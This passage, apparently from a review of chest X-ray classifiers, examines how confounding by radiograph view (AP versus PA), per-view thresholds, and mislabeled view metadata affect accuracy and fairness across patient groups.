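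The way they chose the final network favours the new method. They saved a copy after every 6,400 films, or about 112 copies over the eight passes through the data. For the standard network, they kept the copy with the lowest disease loss. For the new one, they kept the copy with the highest AUC minus the sensitivity gap, and measured both quantities on the same films that supplied the published results. Picking the best of so many copies by the quantity under study makes that quantity look better than it would on new films. This probably doesn't explain the whole 8.5-point drop, but a fair comparison would choose both networks by the same rule and test them on films not used to choose them.

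The AUC for recognising the view fell from 99.3% to 61.2%. It does not have to fall to 50%, the level of chance, because features that show edema will always give some hint of the view. But 61.2% may be too low, because the view output had learned to rely on disease labels that it did not receive in the test. A new probe trained on the finished features might recover more information about the view, as one did in the experiments with generated films.

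### A separate model or threshold for each view

Training a separate model for each view prevents the models from using the view as a clue. Pereira and colleagues mention this remedy but did not test it. Other researchers have applied it to patient groups in heart imaging, training a separate model for each group. In ChestX-ray14, a model trained only on PA films would have just 12% of the films labelled with edema to learn from.

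Training separate models for AP and PA films also doesn't make the scores independent of the view, because each model's scores reflect how common the disease is among its own training films. In ChestX-ray14, the edema label appears on about 4.5% of AP films and 0.4% of PA films, so a well-calibrated AP model would give edema scores about eleven times as high on average. In a single list sorted by score, AP films would again tend to rank above PA films. That may be reasonable for a list of urgent cases, but using the same threshold for both models would bring back the unequal errors.

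A hospital can keep one classifier and set a different threshold for each view. This works well if the scores on AP films are simply higher. If the classifier is also worse at recognising disease on AP films, two thresholds can equalise sensitivity or specificity between views, but not both. Many hospitals cannot currently do this because manufacturers often fix the thresholds.

The best-known use of this remedy concerns race. Several studies have found that classifiers underdiagnose some groups of patients. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely calling a patient healthy. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lotter's 2024 study in *Nature Communications* reduced a difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups by choosing separate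 thresholds for AP and PA films.

A threshold set without regard to race can still lead to different miss rates across racial groups, because the groups differ in how often they have AP films. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) analyses films with an AP share of 75.9% for White patients, 72.1% for Asian patients, 68.9% for Black patients and 66.1% for Hispanic or Latino patients. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of sick patients on AP films and 30% on PA films, and these shares also hold among the sick. It would then miss 14.8% of sick White patients and 16.8% of sick Hispanic or Latino patients, even if it had the same miss rates for both groups within each view. Equal miss rates in the two views would remove the difference.

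Two percentage points is not much, however, and the view seems to explain only part of the racial differences in other classifiers. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 classifiers on films from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, each using one threshold for all patients. Within hospitals, false-alarm rates differed significantly by race for 114 of them. When the researchers compared only films from the same hospital and the same view, the difference remained significant for 102. AUC did not differ significantly by race in any of these comparisons, so the differences in false-alarm rates seem to arise at the threshold. Most would probably remain if AP and PA films had separate thresholds.

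### The same pattern without any AP films

*Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025), a study from Munich, suggests that whether a patient is an inpatient or an outpatient can matter as much as the view. The researchers, some of whom were employees of Siemens Healthineers, set thresholds for the two groups using a year of upright PA films from a university hospital. A radiologist read 200 films from each group to measure accuracy.

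| Pleural effusion | Outpatients, default threshold | Inpatients, default threshold | Outpatients, own threshold | Inpatients, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Sensitivity | 46.8% | 76.3% | 87.2% | 93.5% |
| Specificity | 98.0% | 88.8% | 69.3% | 66.4% |
| Share of all films flagged | 10.6% | 40.6% | 44.0% | 59.1% |

At the default threshold, the tool had higher sensitivity and lower specificity for inpatients. Every film was PA, so a shortcut based on the view could not have caused this, although it would produce the same pattern. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, inpatients scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher, whether or not they had an effusion. Larger effusions could explain the difference among patients with an effusion, and other lung problems could explain it among those without one. A separate threshold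 for each view could not have corrected for this difference, because the same threshold would have applied to all these patients.

Separate thresholds brought the two groups much closer together, but the tool flagged four times as many outpatients as before, and the share of outpatients it classified correctly fell from 86.0% to 73.5%. This was partly because Rudolph and colleagues were looking for the most sensitive setting that could still be useful. They lowered each threshold until a further 1% of sensitivity would have added more than 1% to the share of films flagged.

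For lung nodules in inpatients, the same rule gave a higher threshold, which raised specificity from 68.3% to 82.0% and left sensitivity at 90.9%. A default threshold can therefore be too low for one finding and too high for another in the same patients.

### Using PA films only

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out AP films. Kabak, Baran and Çil (2026), in *Application of deep learning methods*, did so explicitly to prevent confounding by the view. They collected 500 upright PA films from a hospital in Mardin, Turkey, and used them to compare four standard networks. Of these films, 248 came from adults with pneumonia and 252 from adults with normal films.

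The study also excluded patients with pulmonary edema, massive effusions, lung cancer or recent chest surgery. The average age was about 38 in both groups. The networks therefore had to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs in fairly young people who could stand. This is much easier than finding pneumonia in an intensive care patient whose lungs are full of fluid.

The networks' accuracy even on this task is uncertain. The best network found 19 of 24 pneumonias in the test set, a sensitivity of 79% with a margin of error from about 60% to 91%. The published text gives this network an accuracy of 87.1% and an AUC of 0.92, but the summary table gives 79% and 0.90. The plan set aside 75 films for testing, but the results cover only 62.

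Kabak and colleagues recommend a separate test on bedside AP films before clinical use. Pereira and colleagues object to the whole approach, because only patients who can stand would benefit fully from such a classifier. This can leave out many patients, since AP films make up 36% of the frontal films at the hospital where Mitsuyama and colleagues tested their program for recognising the view, and most of the frontal films that Kim and colleagues studied in MIMIC-CXR.

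### When the recorded view is wrong or missing

All these remedies depend on knowing the view, at least during training. Hospitals store the view in the image's header, which staff or machines fill in, often incompletely. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for checking large collections, built using films from 39 centres in seven countries. The header field that describes the image series named a view for only 12,580 of 22,274 films (56.5%). In 2.9% of those, the field would have led a user to treat a side view as a frontal film.

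Public collections can have fewer errors in their view labels. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that 4.18% of MIMIC-CXR images had no recorded view and 0.28% had the wrong one. Like the 2.9%, the 0.28% covers only frontal films and side views mistaken for each other, not AP films mistaken for PA or the reverse. The 3.3% of views that radiologists corrected for Mitsuyama and colleagues includes AP and PA films, but it also includes side views and comes from a single hospital.

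A 3% error rate in the recorded view would hardly affect average accuracy, but it could seriously affect the patients whose films are mislabeled. In the invented example in which AP films score 1 point higher, thresholds of 1.48 for AP films and 0.48 for PA films gave a sensitivity and specificity of 68% in both views. If a PA film is mislabeled as AP, the classifier applies the higher threshold, and the chance of detecting disease on that film drops from 68% to 30%. If an AP film is mislabeled as PA, the chance of a false alarm on a healthy patient rises from 32% to 70%. Using a separate model for each view creates a similar problem, because a mislabeled film goes to a model that was not trained on its view.

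Adversarial training and gradient reversal should tolerate a few random errors in the view labels, since the adversary can still learn the difference between the views from the correctly labelled films. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If one department records all its AP films as PA, the adversary is trained to classify those films as PA, and the classifier can still treat them differently from true PA films. The same mistake would also add bedside films, unnoticed, to a collection meant to be PA only.

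A program that recognises the view from the image can fill in missing records and catch many errors. It is more dependable if the text on the films is erased before training, because printed words such as PORTABLE vary between hospitals. Selby and colleagues found that a network trained on ordinary films to recognise the view became less accurate once they erased the text, whereas networks trained on films without text did well.

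The checker's own mistakes can also be linked to disease. Mitsuyama and colleagues' program classed some PA films of patients with large hearts as AP. If a hospital used such a program to choose the threshold for flagging an enlarged heart, and the threshold was higher for AP films, these patients' enlarged hearts would be less likely to be flagged.
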